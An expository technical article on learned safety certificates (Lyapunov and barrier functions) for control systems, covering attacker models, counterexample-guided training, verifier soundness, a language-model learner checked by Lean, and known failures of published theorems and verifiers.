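# When a learned safety certificate can be trusted against an attacker who searches for its failures

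## What a safety certificate claims, and what an attacker looks for

A safety certificate is a function used to prove, without simulation, how a system will behave for the rest of time. The function assigns a number to every state the system can be in and must satisfy a few inequalities. If the inequalities hold at every point of a stated region, the system stays out of danger or settles into a steady state. The theory is more than a century old and comes from control engineering, where people apply it to vehicles, robots and power grids. For most of that time, finding a certificate took manual work and some luck, but more recently researchers have started to train neural networks for the task. *Safe Control with Learned Certificates* (Dawson, Gao and Fan, 2022) surveys the results, which include a quadrotor that flies through the turbulence of its own propellers and provably safe control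 of more than 1,000 agents at once.

A trained network is only a candidate certificate, because it can satisfy the inequalities at every training point and violate them somewhere in between. If chance decides which conditions the system meets, a tiny bad region may never matter. But an optimizing adversary uses gradients, repeated queries or knowledge of the certificate to search for the worst permitted input, and that search will lead to the bad region. How much a certificate protects against such an attacker depends on exactly which statement has been proved.

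### States, controllers and trajectories

The state x of a system is the list of numbers that describes it at one moment, such as a drone's position and velocity. The dynamics are the rule f that produces the next state from the current state and an input u. A controller π is a rule for choosing that input from the state, u = π(x). Combining the two gives a closed loop, x(t+1) = f(x(t), π(x(t))), in which the next state depends only on the current one. A trajectory is the sequence of states that the closed loop produces from a given start. In continuous time, the closed loop is a differential equation, dx/dt = f(x). Most real systems are also subject to a disturbance d, a push that the controller does not choose. The usual example is wind, but an opponent can also cause a disturbance.

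One very small system is enough to show most of what matters:

x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + d(t)

The state x is a single number, such as how far a vehicle has drifted from the middle of its lane. The equation already includes the controller, which halves the drift at each step before the disturbance shifts the vehicle. The vehicle starts with |x| ≤ 0.8 and is unsafe once |x| exceeds 1.

### Lyapunov functions

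A Lyapunov function V proves that a system comes to rest. It works like a stock of energy that only ever drains. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, a tutorial on a program that checks such functions, state the discrete-time version for a set S around the rest point. V is zero at the rest point and positive everywhere else in S, and for some constant κ > 0 every step from x to x⁺ satisfies

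V(x⁺) − V(x) ≤ −κV(x).

The proof is that each step multiplies V by at most 1 − κ, so after t steps V is at most (1 − κ)ᵗ times its starting value, which goes to zero. If V is continuous and S is closed and bounded, the state must then go to the rest point, because V is zero nowhere else. With d = 0, the vehicle has the Lyapunov function V(x) = |x| with κ = 0.5, and a drift of 0.8 shrinks to 0.4, then 0.2, and so on.

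The argument implicitly requires S to be forward invariant, meaning that every trajectory that starts in S stays in S. The inequality is known to hold only inside S, so the proof doesn't cover a trajectory that leaves it. Li and colleagues ensure invariance by defining S as the part of a box where V is below some level ρ, and separately checking that the next state lands in the box. Since V has decreased, it is still below ρ, so the next state is also in S.

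In continuous time, the rate of change ∇V(x)·f(x) replaces the difference. If this rate is never positive, trajectories that start near the rest point stay near it. If the rate is negative everywhere except at the rest point, they converge to it.

With the disturbance back on, a steady push keeps the vehicle from converging to zero, but its state can still be bounded. Suppose each step gives V(x⁺) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) + v, where v is the most that a disturbance can add. Then the set where V ≤ ρ is forward invariant whenever v/κ ≤ ρ, because (1 − κ)ρ + v is then at most ρ. For the vehicle, with pushes of up to 0.5, v/κ = 0.5/0.5 = 1, which is exactly the edge of the lane.

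### Barrier functions

Often a system doesn't need to settle. A vehicle can move around within its lane indefinitely, as long as it never leaves. *Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates* (Prajna and Jadbabaie, 2004) introduced a certificate for this weaker property in hybrid systems, which combine continuous motion with switches between modes. Prajna had used the idea a year earlier to check models. The zero level of the certificate function separates the unsafe region from every trajectory that starts in a given set, and this can be shown without computing the trajectories.

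Their function is positive on the unsafe side. Much later work flips the sign, and so does Liu (2020), in *Converse Barrier Functions via Lyapunov Functions*. With B ≥ 0 meaning safe, B is a barrier function in discrete time if:

1. B(x) ≥ 0 at every permitted starting state;
2. B(x) < 0 at every unsafe state;
3. B(f(x) + d) ≥ 0 for every x with B(x) ≥ 0 and every permitted d.

The proof is by induction. B is nonnegative at the start, and by condition 3, if B is nonnegative at one step, it is nonnegative at the next. So B is never negative, and by condition 2 the state is never unsafe.

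For the vehicle, take B(x) = 1 − |x|. (Liu also requires B to be smooth, and this one has a kink at zero, but the discrete-time proof doesn't use derivatives.) B is at least 0.2 on the starting set and negative exactly where |x| > 1. Condition 3 holds because |0.5x + d| ≤ 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 whenever |x| ≤ 1 and |d| ≤ 0.5. The certificate is therefore valid for every push of size up to 0.5. The same arithmetic shows that B after a step is at least half of B before it, so an attacker can at most halve the margin at each step.

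An attacker who can push by 0.6 gets out in two steps:

| Step | x with d = 0.5 | B(x) | x with d = 0.6 | B(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 1.1 | −0.1 |

There is no slack in the 0.5. A steady push of 0.51 also takes the vehicle from 0.8 past 1, in four steps.

In continuous time, condition 3 requires ∇B(x)·(f(x) + d) > 0 wherever B(x) = 0, for every permitted d. This means the system must be moving inwards whenever it is at the edge of the safe set. If a trajectory escaped, there would be a last moment before the escape at which B was zero. B would be strictly rising at that moment, so it would be positive just afterwards, which contradicts the escape.

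The strict inequality matters. The 2004 theorem allowed the rate at the edge to be zero, and Liu notes that this version is unsound, meaning that it can certify an unsafe system as safe. *Characterizing Safety*, by Konda, Ames and Coogan, gives the counterexample B(x) = x³ with dx/dt = −1, where the candidate safe set is x ≥ 0. At the edge of this set the slope of x³ is zero, so the rate of change of B is also zero and the weak inequality holds, but the state still crosses the edge. If the state starts at 1 and every x ≤ −1 is unsafe, all the weak conditions hold, yet the system reaches the unsafe region after two units of time. *Optimization-Based Methods for Nonlinear and Hybrid Systems Verification* (Prajna, 2005) has the strict inequality, but *Automated and Formal Synthesis of Neural Barrier Certificates for Dynamical Models* (Peruffo, Ahmed and Abate, 2020) still uses the weak one.

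A common alternative is to require ∇B(x)·f(x) ≥ −αB(x) over the whole domain, for some constant α > 0. B then falls towards zero no faster than exponentially, so it never crosses zero. The function x³ fails this test because 3x² is far larger than αx³ near zero.

### A broken certificate is not an unsafe system

Suppose the disturbance is off again, the vehicle starts between 0.5 and 0.8, and training produces the candidate B(x) = 0.3 − |x − 0.7|, whose safe set is the interval [0.4, 1]. Conditions 1 and 2 hold, but condition 3 fails because the state 0.5 moves to 0.25, where B is −0.15. So 0.5 is a counterexample, a state at which a certificate's inequality fails, and any competent falsifier (a search program that looks for counterexamples) would find it at once. An attacker who finds it has refuted the certificate, but the vehicle is still safe because its drift halves at every step and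 never reaches 1. Going back to 1 − |x| restores the proof. A counterexample can also be a state that the system never visits, such as 0.45, which breaks condition 3 but lies on no trajectory from this start.

Prajna and Jadbabaie ran into a milder form of the same problem. They wanted to show that a switching controller keeps one variable within ±5 under disturbances of size up to 1. The system was safe over that whole range, but their first search gave a proof only for disturbances up to 0.005. They raised that to 0.625 by checking a less demanding form of the inequality with the same function, and then reached 1 with a new function.

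Liu proves that if a system is safe under every disturbance up to some size δ, then under mild technical conditions a barrier function exists for every smaller size, and one can build it from a Lyapunov function V as B = c − V for a suitable constant c. (The vehicle's certificate has this form, with c = 1 and V = |x|.) Without this margin of robustness, a safe system may have no continuous barrier function of the state alone. Maghenem and Sanfelice, in *On the Converse Safety Problem for Differential Inclusions*, construct such a system with smooth dynamics, so failing to find a certificate is weak evidence that a system is unsafe.

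### Four attackers

The certificate already covers an attacker who picks the starting state or the disturbances but stays inside the declared sets, because its conditions must hold "for every x" and "for every d". Condition 3 requires the smallest value of B(f(x) + d), over all safe x and all permitted d, to be nonnegative, and an optimizing attacker searches for that same smallest value. Gradients, full knowledge of B and seeing the state before choosing the next push do not help the attacker, because the induction assumes nothing about how d(t) is chosen from the permitted set. Prajna defines safety the same way, as the absence of any permitted disturbance signal that leads to an unsafe state. *Robust Adaptive Discrete-Time Control Barrier Certificate* (Liu, Alan and colleagues, 2025) likewise requires the state to stay safe for every infinite sequence of disturbances from a known set.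 Against the vehicle, the attacker's best strategy is to push outwards by 0.5 every time, which gives 0.9, 0.95, 0.975 and so on, never reaching 1. This guarantee depends on a proof that covers every point. If someone has only tested the candidate on many points, an attacker may still find a failure at a point that was not tested.

A push of 0.6 is outside the perturbation set, which is the set of changes that the certificate allows an attacker to make. The theorem is still true, but it covers only pushes of up to 0.5, so it gives no guarantee against this attack.

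An attacker could also tamper with the certificate itself by supplying the function or network that gets verified. Peruffo and colleagues separate a learner, which trains the candidate and need not be trustworthy, from a verifier, a program that tries to prove the inequalities at every point. A malicious candidate can then do no more harm than a badly trained one, since a sound verifier approves neither. The attacker can still look for a candidate on which the verifier errs, such as x³ for any verifier that checks the weak edge condition. The supplier also must not write the safety requirement, because even a correct certificate that the vehicle never drifts beyond 5 is useless in a lane that ends at 1.

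Poisoned training data can affect the candidate B or the dynamics f, which engineers often learn from data too. If it affects only B, the candidate will probably fail its check, and only time is lost. If it affects f, the verifier can produce a correct proof about the wrong dynamics. Suppose that doctored measurements yield a factor of 0.5 for a vehicle whose true factor is 0.6. The verifier's proof will be correct for 0.5 but may not hold for the real vehicle.

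### The four premises

Trust that the real vehicle will stay in its lane rests on four premises, and no three of them are enough.

1. The inequalities hold everywhere in the declared set. An attacker needs only one bad point to aim at, however small the region around it.

2. The model matches the real system. With a true factor of 0.6, two permitted pushes of 0.5 take the vehicle from 0.8 to 0.98 and then to 1.088. Liu and colleagues build some of this doubt into the proof by letting unknown parameters lie anywhere in a known set. That has a price (if the factor may be as high as 0.6, the certificate 1 − |x| covers pushes of only 0.4), and the known set still has to contain the truth.

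3. The specification, the formal statement of what counts as safe, captures the harm. If there is a kerb at 0.92, two permitted pushes of 0.5 put the vehicle into it at 0.95, with B still positive.

4. The attacker stays within the declared powers. No property of B can enforce this. Something outside the mathematics, such as a weak motor or a locked door, has to keep the push at 0.5.

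## How certificates are learned from counterexamples and then checked

Only one of the four premises is purely mathematical, namely that the inequalities hold at every point of the declared set. Researchers try to prove it with a loop between the learner and the verifier. Whenever the verifier returns a counterexample instead of a proof, the learner adds it to its training data and retrains. This loop is called counterexample-guided inductive synthesis and comes from research on writing computer programs automatically.

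*Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (Mandal, Amir and colleagues, 2024) reviews how control engineering adopted the loop. Neural Lyapunov Control, a 2019 framework, trained a controller and its Lyapunov function together and used a solver to find counterexamples for retraining both. FOSSIL, a 2021 tool, implemented the loop for Lyapunov and barrier functions.

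### Training on violations

Training needs a number that measures how badly a candidate breaks the conditions. Chen, Molu and Fazlyab (2024), in *Verification-Aided Learning of Neural Network Barrier Functions with Termination Guarantees*, add up three averages. With B ≥ 0 meaning safe (they use the opposite sign), these are:

- the average of max(0, −B(x)) over sampled starting states;
- the average of max(0, B(x)) over sampled unsafe states;
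- the average of max(0, γB(x) − B(f(x))) over samples from the whole workspace.

Each penalty is zero where its inequality holds and grows with the size of the violation. The last penalty enforces B(f(x)) ≥ γB(x) for some constant γ ≥ 0, which is slightly stricter than condition 3. The vehicle's certificate 1 − |x| satisfies this inequality with γ = 0.5, since B falls by at most half at each step. Gradient descent then adjusts the network's weights to reduce the total penalty.

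A total loss of zero does not prove that a candidate is valid, because the samples may miss the states where it fails. For the vehicle that starts between 0.5 and 0.8 with no disturbance, the faulty candidate B(x) = 0.3 − |x − 0.7| has a loss of exactly zero with γ = 0.5 if the workspace samples are 0.9, 0.95 and 1. When the counterexample 0.5 is added, B is 0.1 there and −0.15 at the next state, so the penalty is 0.05 + 0.15 = 0.2, which gradient descent can then reduce.

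A full round goes like this:

1. The learner trains the candidate on the current samples.
2. A falsifier searches for violations. If it finds any, the round skips the verifier, which is much slower.
3. If the falsifier finds nothing, the verifier runs. A proof ends the loop.
4. Otherwise the learner adds the counterexamples to its samples and retrains.

Adding a single point to the training data has little effect on a network, so both teams also sample points near each counterexample. Mandal and colleagues also design their penalties to reach zero only when the inequality holds by a small margin. When retrained, networks that start from their old weights often do worse on new points than networks trained from scratch, so Chen and colleagues shrink the old weights towards zero and mix in some random ones.

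### Why the loop may never end

Retraining can fix the inequality at one state and break it at another. Chen and colleagues point out that the new network may be no closer to a valid certificate than the old one, so the loop can run forever even when a valid certificate exists.

The remedy is to freeze every layer of the network except the last after ordinary training. The last layer computes a weighted sum, so B(x) = c·φ(x) + b, where φ(x) is the list of numbers that the earlier layers produce. The method then adjusts only c and b. At any fixed state, the conditions are linear inequalities in c and b, and each inequality allows only the weights on one side of a flat plane. The weights that satisfy every inequality form a convex region, one without dents or holes.

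Each counterexample now rules out every candidate on the wrong side of a plane, not just one candidate. The learner always proposes a point near the middle of the remaining region, so each counterexample removes a large part of it. If the valid weights contain a ball of radius ε, the search finds valid weights within O(n²/ε²) rounds, where n is the number of weights in the last layer. If no region remains, no last layer will work and the earlier layers need more training.

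The vehicle example shows why the ball condition matters. Let φ(x) = |x|, write the candidate as B(x) = b − c|x|, and keep γ = 0.5. Against pushes of up to 0.4, the conditions reduce to 0.8c ≤ b ≤ c with c > 0, so the valid weights form a wedge that contains a ball. Against pushes of up to 0.5, the conditions reduce to b = c, and the valid weights form a line. No ball fits inside a line, so the termination theorem no longer applies, even though 1 − |x| is a valid certificate.

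Chen and colleagues actually train several functions at once, with a matrix in place of γ. The problem stays convex, and several simple functions can replace one complicated function. In one linear example, two linear functions are enough, while a single function would have to be at least quadratic.

The experiments tested the method on two systems with neural controllers: a double integrator (a point with a position and a velocity) and a quadrotor with six state variables. Each setting had eight runs of up to two hours. The two verifiers work differently, as explained below.

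| System | Verifier | Successes with fine-tuning | Successes without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double integrator | Mixed-integer | 5 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Double integrator | α,β-CROWN | 4 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
| Quadrotor | Mixed-integer | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Quadrotor | α,β-CROWN | 6 of 8 | 1 of 8 |

With only eight runs, a result of 5 against 3 means little, though 6 against 1 is harder to attribute to chance. Fine-tuned runs still failed in three of the four settings, because the guarantee depends on a good φ and doesn't limit running time. The double integrator rows also don't compare the verifiers fairly, since α,β-CROWN was given a smaller workspace.

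### Making the problem smaller

Giving the loop an easier problem is another way to get it to finish. Mandal and colleagues wanted to prove that a small spacecraft always docks with another and never breaks a speed limit that tightens as it approaches. The controller was a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to earn a reward. They had good reason to want a proof, because in simulations with 4,000 random trials per network, a controller with two layers of 64 neurons always kept to the limit, but one with two layers of 32 did so only 5% of the time.

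The certificate V combines the roles of a Lyapunov function and a barrier function. It is low at the starting states and high at the unsafe ones, and it must fall by at least a fixed amount at every step until the spacecraft docks. Because V starts low and keeps falling, the spacecraft can't reach an unsafe state. V also has a lower limit, so it can't fall forever, and the spacecraft must eventually dock. The loop retrains the controller together with V, so a counterexample can improve the system as well as the proof.

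Mandal and colleagues tried five starting regions, with five attempts at each and 12 hours per attempt. Ordinary training succeeded once, on the smallest region. They then fixed V by hand at a low value in the docking region and a high value in the unsafe region, which makes one condition true by construction and the others easier to learn. With this change, the loop produced proofs for starts up to 3 metres from the target along each axis, but not up to 4 or 5 metres.

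Chaining certificates extends coverage to more distant starting points. The region one certificate covers becomes the goal for the next controller, which only has to reach it safely. Five certificates linked this way cover starting points up to 11 metres away along each axis, and the whole chain took about 5.7 hours.

### Searching for failures and ruling them out

The usual falsifier is projected gradient descent. It starts from a large batch of states and moves each one in the direction that most reduces the margin by which the inequality holds. If a state leaves the permitted set, the program moves it back in. The search succeeds if any margin drops below zero. Attackers use the same method against neural networks, so the learner has already trained a candidate against one optimizing attacker before the verifier checks it.

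That protection may not extend to an attacker who searches harder. Suppose the margin at each state x between −1 and 1 is the smaller of x² + 0.05 and 400|x − 0.9| − 0.1. The first expression is smaller almost everywhere, so gradient descent nearly always slides to x = 0 and ends with a margin of 0.05. But in a notch less than 0.005 wide around x = 0.9, the margin drops to −0.1. A search from 100 random starting points has about a 79% chance of missing the notch, while one from 2,000 has less than a 1% chance. An attacker who can read the formula can locate the notch directly, without random search.

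A verifier has to account for every point, so its proof doesn't depend on how well anyone searched. It is sound if everything it reports as proved is true. It is complete if, given enough time, it can prove or find a counterexample to every claim in its class. Protection against stronger attackers depends on soundness, while incompleteness only leaves some good candidates unproved.

### Satisfiability solvers

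To prove that an inequality holds everywhere, a satisfiability solver searches for a state where it fails. If the solver returns "unsat", no such state exists and the inequality is proved. If it returns "sat", it also provides a counterexample. Solvers such as Z3 handle polynomials exactly. dReal also handles sines, cosines and exponentials, but only to within a numerical tolerance δ. If it returns "δ-sat", a slightly loosened version of the problem has a solution, which neither proves nor refutes the original inequality.

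### Exact methods for piecewise-linear networks

Many certificates are ReLU networks, in which each neuron outputs max(0, z) for an input z. A neuron is either off, and outputs zero, or on, and passes its input through unchanged. The network is linear for any fixed set of "on" neurons, so it divides the state space into flat-sided regions and is linear on each one. Mixed-integer programming uses this structure by giving every neuron a yes-or-no variable for whether it is on. Marabou, the verifier in the spacecraft study, is built specifically for such networks.

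The number of regions can double with every added neuron, but a continuous-time barrier function doesn't need a check of them all, because the decisive condition applies only at the edge of the safe set. The method of Ren, Xue and colleagues, in *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates*, follows that edge. It takes one point on each side and repeatedly halves the segment between them until it has located the edge. From there it steps into neighbouring regions that the edge also crosses, until no new ones turn up. (This finds all of them if the edge is a single connected piece.)

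Inside each region, B(x) = w·x + b for some fixed w and b. Under mild conditions on its shape, the safe set is forward invariant exactly when w·f(x) ≥ 0 at every edge point of every such region. The weak inequality is enough here because a linear piece that crosses zero has a nonzero slope, unlike x³, whose slope vanished at the edge.

Because the condition is exact, a violation refutes the certificate. Ren and colleagues checked 24 networks on four systems with two to six state variables, and proved 17 valid and 7 false. An earlier method that enumerated combinations of regions verified only five of the 24, all on the two-dimensional system, and had no way to refute any. The new method still has to check the dynamics inside each region. For non-polynomial systems it uses dReal, which can leave a case undecided, although it didn't in these tests.

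### Bounds, and splitting where they fail

A verifier can show that an expression is positive by finding a lower bound above zero, without computing the exact minimum. For example, x² − x + 0.3 has a minimum of 0.05 for x between 0 and 1, at x = 0.5. A crude bound treats each term separately. Since x² is at least 0 and −x is at least −1, the sum is at least −0.7, which is too low to show that the expression is positive.

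Branch and bound cuts the interval in half and tries again on each piece. On a piece that starts at a and has width w, x² is at least a² and −x is at least −(a + w), so the bound is

a² − a + 0.3 − w.

The first three terms are the value of the expression at a, so the bound falls short of that value by exactly w. The hardest piece is the one that starts at 0.5, where the bound is 0.05 − w. It turns positive only when w is below 0.05. Repeated halving gives a width of 1/16 = 0.0625, which is too wide, and then 1/32 = 0.03125, which works. Pieces that already have a proof need no further splitting:

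| Width of pieces | Pieces checked | Pieces still unproved | Lowest bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | −0.7 |
| 1/2 | 2 | 2 | −0.45 |
| 1/4 | 4 | 3 | −0.2 |
| 1/8 | 6 | 5 | −0.075 |
| 1/16 | 10 | 3 | −0.0125 |
| 1/32 | 6 | 0 | 0.01875 |

The proof takes 29 checks and divides the interval into 15 pieces of different widths. The checks are concentrated where the expression comes closest to zero, which is also where an attacker would search.

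If the true minimum is exactly zero, this method never finishes. With 0.25 in place of 0.3, the expression is still never negative, but the piece that starts at 0.5 has the lower bound −w however small w gets. A trained margin helps because it leaves the verifier some slack.

Interval bounds are loose because they ignore that both terms contain the same x. The bound of −0.7 combines x² = 0 with x = 1, which can't both be true. Linear bounds avoid this by keeping x as a variable in both terms. The line x − 0.25 touches the curve x² at 0.5 and lies below it everywhere else. Replacing x² with this line gives x − 0.25 − x + 0.3 = 0.05, the exact minimum, without any splitting. The result depends on the choice of line, since the flat bound x² ≥ 0 is also valid but gives −0.7 again.

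The verifier α,β-CROWN, the subject of the tutorial by Li and colleagues, does this for whole networks. It encloses every nonlinear step between two straight lines. For example, if a neuron's input z lies between −1 and 1, then max(0, z) is at most 0.5z + 0.5 and at least αz, where the program can choose any α from 0 to 1. It works backwards from the output, replacing each layer with its lines, until one linear function of the state bounds the whole expression from below. The minimum of that function over a box is easy to compute.

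One bounding pass takes about as much computation as a gradient. The program first runs projected gradient descent to look quickly for a counterexample, then tries a single bounding pass over the whole box. If neither settles the question, it splits the box and bounds tens of thousands of pieces in parallel on a graphics processor, while searching them for counterexamples. If time runs out, it returns "unknown", which is no reason to trust the certificate.

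Training can also use the bound. Gradient descent can adjust a network's weights to raise the bound over a whole box, whereas the ordinary loop raises the margin only at sampled points. Training then accounts for the worst case in the box, even if a search would miss it. If the boxes cover the domain and every bound ends up positive, the bounds prove that the trained network is a valid certificate. In one quadrotor example, Li and colleagues found that a network trained this way was five times faster to verify than one trained on counterexamples.

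### A language model as the learner

The learner can be a language model instead of a neural network in training. *LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which writes the certificate as a short formula and, where the system needs a controller, writes a formula for that too. The software around the model turns the theorem's conditions into a list of proof obligations and tests them at sampled states. If a candidate passes these tests, the software sends some obligations straight to Lean, a proof assistant whose small core, the kernel, checks every step of a formal proof. Satisfiability solvers try to prove the rest, and any they can't settle also go to Lean. The software returns counterexamples and failed proofs to the model, which gets up to five attempts at a certificate.

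One of their examples has two state variables and two control inputs, u₀ and u₁, each limited to the range from −1 to 1:

dx₁/dt = x₂ + u₀

dx₂/dt = −0.3x₁ − 0.2(1 + cos x₁)x₂ − 0.1x₁³ + u₁

The system starts within 0.6 of the origin and must stay out of a disc of radius 1 around the point (2, 2). The model's first proposal was B = 1 − x₁² − x₂², whose safe set is the disc of radius 1 around the origin, with the controller u₀ = −x₁/(1 + x₁²) and u₁ = −x₂/(1 + x₂²). This gives four obligations:

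1. Both control inputs stay between −1 and 1.
2. B ≥ 0 at every starting state.
3. B < 0 at every unsafe state.
4. dB/dt > 0 wherever B = 0.

The solvers quickly proved obligations 1 to 3, which have plenty of slack. (B is at least 0.64 on the starting set and below −2.3 on the unsafe disc.) Obligation 4 contains a cosine, which the solvers Z3 and Yices can't handle. dReal needs a finite range for every variable, but this problem allows the whole plane. The remaining solver, cvc5, timed out after 30 seconds.

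So obligation 4 went to Lean, with the language model writing the proof. Its first two attempts failed on a wrong lemma name and a mismatched argument, and the third passed. The argument is short enough to follow by hand. With the controller in place,

dB/dt = 2x₁²/(1 + x₁²) + 2x₂²/(1 + x₂²) + (0.2x₁² − 1.4)x₁x₂ + 0.4(1 + cos x₁)x₂².

Where B = 0, x₁² + x₂² = 1. The first two terms are at least x₁² and x₂², so their sum is at least 1. In absolute value, the product x₁x₂ is at most 0.5 and the bracket in front of it is at most 1.4, so the third term is at least −0.7. The last term is never negative, so the total is at least 0.3.

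Cao and colleagues also built DynaCertBench, a benchmark of 105 stability and safety problems. They drew 80 from earlier papers, made 11 by extending known systems, and constructed 14 new ones. The framework verified 81 and found no proof for the other 24 within the limits. The model's first proposals, without feedback, would have solved 63.

FOSSIL 2.0, the newer version of the tool, can handle 49 of the problems. It verified 8 of them under its own conditions, and 5 of those results also held under the exact conditions. The new framework verified 38. The same people built the framework and the benchmark and made this comparison, and older tools solved two problems that the framework missed.

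To measure what Lean contributed, Cao and colleagues froze the 81 successful certificates and gave the solvers 15 minutes for each obligation. The solvers alone verified 59 certificates, and Lean alone verified 64. The 22 that the solvers left unresolved were all for systems with non-polynomial terms. The longer limit added only one certificate, since the solvers had already verified the other 58 with a limit of 30 seconds.

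The language model also depended heavily on the checker's error messages. Its first Lean proofs failed for 26 obligations. It repaired only one of these proofs when told just that the proof had failed, but 21 when given structured feedback on the type and location of each error.

Nobody has to trust the language model, just as nobody had to trust the learner that Peruffo and colleagues kept separate from their verifier. In the Lean proof, the model may write only the body. The software fixes the definitions and the statement to be proved, and it rejects placeholders for missing steps and any axioms beyond Lean's standard ones. Cao and colleagues also proved in Lean that the conditions imply safety, which guards against errors like the weak edge condition. To get a bad certificate accepted, an attacker who controlled the model would have to find a bug in the software that translates the problem,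 in a solver or in the Lean kernel, or else exploit whatever the specification leaves open. The specification leaves more open than it may seem, because the model also writes the controller, and the four obligations don't forbid a controller that is harmful in some other way.

The results still depend heavily on trusting the solvers. The 81 certificates rest on 296 obligations, and for 253 of those obligations the only evidence is a solver's "unsat", with no proof for the kernel to check. Someone who trusts only the kernel can rely on the Lean-only run, which proved every obligation for 64 of the 81 certificates. The other 17 were not fully proved within that run's time limits.

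## When a "verified" result is wrong

A solver's "unsat" is only as good as the solver, and even a correct "unsat" can be about the wrong inequality or the wrong program. The verifier's soundness therefore covers only part of what people want from the word "verified". For the guarantee to reach a running system, three claims must hold:

1. The theorem is right: the inequalities really imply safety or stability.
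2. The proof is right: the inequalities hold at every real-valued state in the declared set.
3. The program is right: the software that runs computes the function that the verifier analysed.

All three have failed in published work, and researchers have built deliberate attacks on the proof and on the program.

### A theorem with a missing premise

The weak edge condition that x³ satisfies was an error in a theorem. A more recent error concerns the rest point. Trajectories can converge to a rest point x* only if the system can stay there, so at x* the controller must output exactly u*, the input that holds the system in place. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling and Iterative Domain Expansion*, found that two published methods got this wrong, which made the methods' convergence guarantees unsound.

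One was the 2019 framework Neural Lyapunov Control. The controller in its code had no constant term, so its output at the origin was always zero. That is correct for an upright pendulum but not for a vehicle following a curved path, which has to keep steering. In the model that Li and colleagues use, a vehicle of length l on a curve of radius r needs u* = l/r. The other was a 2024 method by Wang and Fazlyab, and none of its released controllers met the condition. At the origin, where the input should be 0, the controllers' outputs were 0.3733 for the double integrator and −0.0633 for the Van der Pol oscillator, both standard test systems.

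A verifier can easily miss such an error if it skips the states around the rest point. For example, if the vehicle's controller has a small constant error, so that x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + 0.01 with no disturbance, V(x) = |x| still falls at every state with |x| > 0.02. If the verifier leaves out the states with |x| ≤ 0.05, all its checks succeed, yet the vehicle settles at 0.02 instead of 0.

Li and colleagues avoid the problem by construction. Their controller is

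u(x) = c·tanh(N(x) − N(x*) + tanh⁻¹(u*/c)),

where N is a neural network and c is the largest input allowed. At x* the two network terms cancel, which leaves exactly u*, whatever the weights are.

### Proving a slightly different inequality

People leave out the neighbourhood of the rest point because V and its rate of change both go to zero there, so the inequality has no slack to absorb a verifier's loose bounds.

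This does no harm if the verifier also shows that the excluded set is forward invariant and the claim is changed to match. In the vehicle example, a state with |x| ≤ 0.05 moves to one with |x| ≤ 0.035. So the vehicle gets within 0.05 of the middle of the lane and stays there, which may be enough, although it doesn't converge to the middle.

Li and colleagues prove a general version for two levels c₁ < c₂. If V strictly decreases wherever it lies between these levels, and no trajectory with V ≤ c₂ can leave through the sides of the box under study, then every trajectory that starts with V ≤ c₂ reaches the set V ≤ c₁ in finite time. It then stays there, because to leave, V would have to increase between the two levels, where it can only decrease. In their examples, the excluded set took up less than 0.1% of the certified region.

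Earlier work often excluded a small rectangle instead. V varies along the rectangle's edge, so a trajectory can enter at a low value of V and leave at a higher one, because nobody has checked how V changes inside. The fix is to set c₁ to at least the largest value of V on the rectangle and claim only that trajectories end up below that level.

A second relaxation replaces functions such as sine with the first terms of their Taylor series, because many solvers handle only polynomials. The proof is then about a different system. For example, with x − x³/6 in place of sin x, a solver can correctly prove that x − sin x ≥ x³/6 for all x ≥ 0, but with the real sine the inequality is false at every positive x. A proof can still use the polynomial if it treats the error, which is at most |x|⁵/120 here, as one more disturbance.

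The third relaxation is δ-satisfiability, the looser test that dReal uses. Its "unsat" is still a proof of the exact inequality. If the inequality says that an expression is positive everywhere, "δ-sat" means only that the expression is at most δ somewhere. For a solver that works as specified, the possible answers depend on the smallest value of the expression:

| Smallest value | Inequality | Possible answers |
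|---|---|---|
| 0 or less | false | δ-sat |
| above 0, up to δ | true | δ-sat or unsat |
| above δ | true | unsat |

The expression x² − x + 0.3 is always positive, with a minimum of 0.05. The solver may still return "δ-sat" at δ = 0.1, but it must return "unsat" at δ = 0.01.

A solver can return "δ-sat" even when the expression drops to −100, so the result doesn't mean that the condition is "true to within δ". Cao and colleagues list accepting "δ-sat" results among the compromises they found in existing certificate benchmarks. A smaller δ helps only where the condition holds with some slack. There is no slack around a rest point, so no positive δ is small enough there.

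### Bugs in verifiers

Even when the target is exact, the verifier can have bugs, since it is a large program. These are hard to notice because a false proof of a difficult statement looks just like a true one. In the 2023 VNN-COMP, an annual competition for neural network verifiers, Marabou reported proofs for every instance of one benchmark. No other tool could refute any of them, and the results turned out only later to be unsound.

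Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, got around this by planting counterexamples. They trained 26 small classifiers, each meant to give a constant answer within a small box around certain inputs. They trained each network to give a wrong answer, by a small margin, at one chosen point near the side of a box, and to resist attacks in the rest of the box. They kept a planted point only if strong attacks failed to find it, including a gradient search with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each. 206 points survived. These points work like the narrow notch at x = 0.9 in the earlier example.

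Three verifiers "proved" some of these false statements. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both failed on two networks with average-pooling layers, which replace each small window of an image with its mean. On one of these networks, both tools accepted all nine false statements in one of their two modes. Both use a code library that treated each window as if it started where the previous one ended, which wasn't true of these networks. The library's developers have since fixed the bug, but it shows that agreement between two tools is weak evidence if they share code. The 2023 version of Marabou accepted 29 false statements on three other networks, for unknown reasons.

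SoundnessBench is now part of the competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports eight penalties for NeuralSAT on it and one for α,β-CROWN. A penalty can mean a false proof, or a claimed counterexample that was missing or failed its check. The competition also had 12 questions about neural safety certificates for control systems, and α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and a new tool called Vibecheck answered all of them without a penalty.

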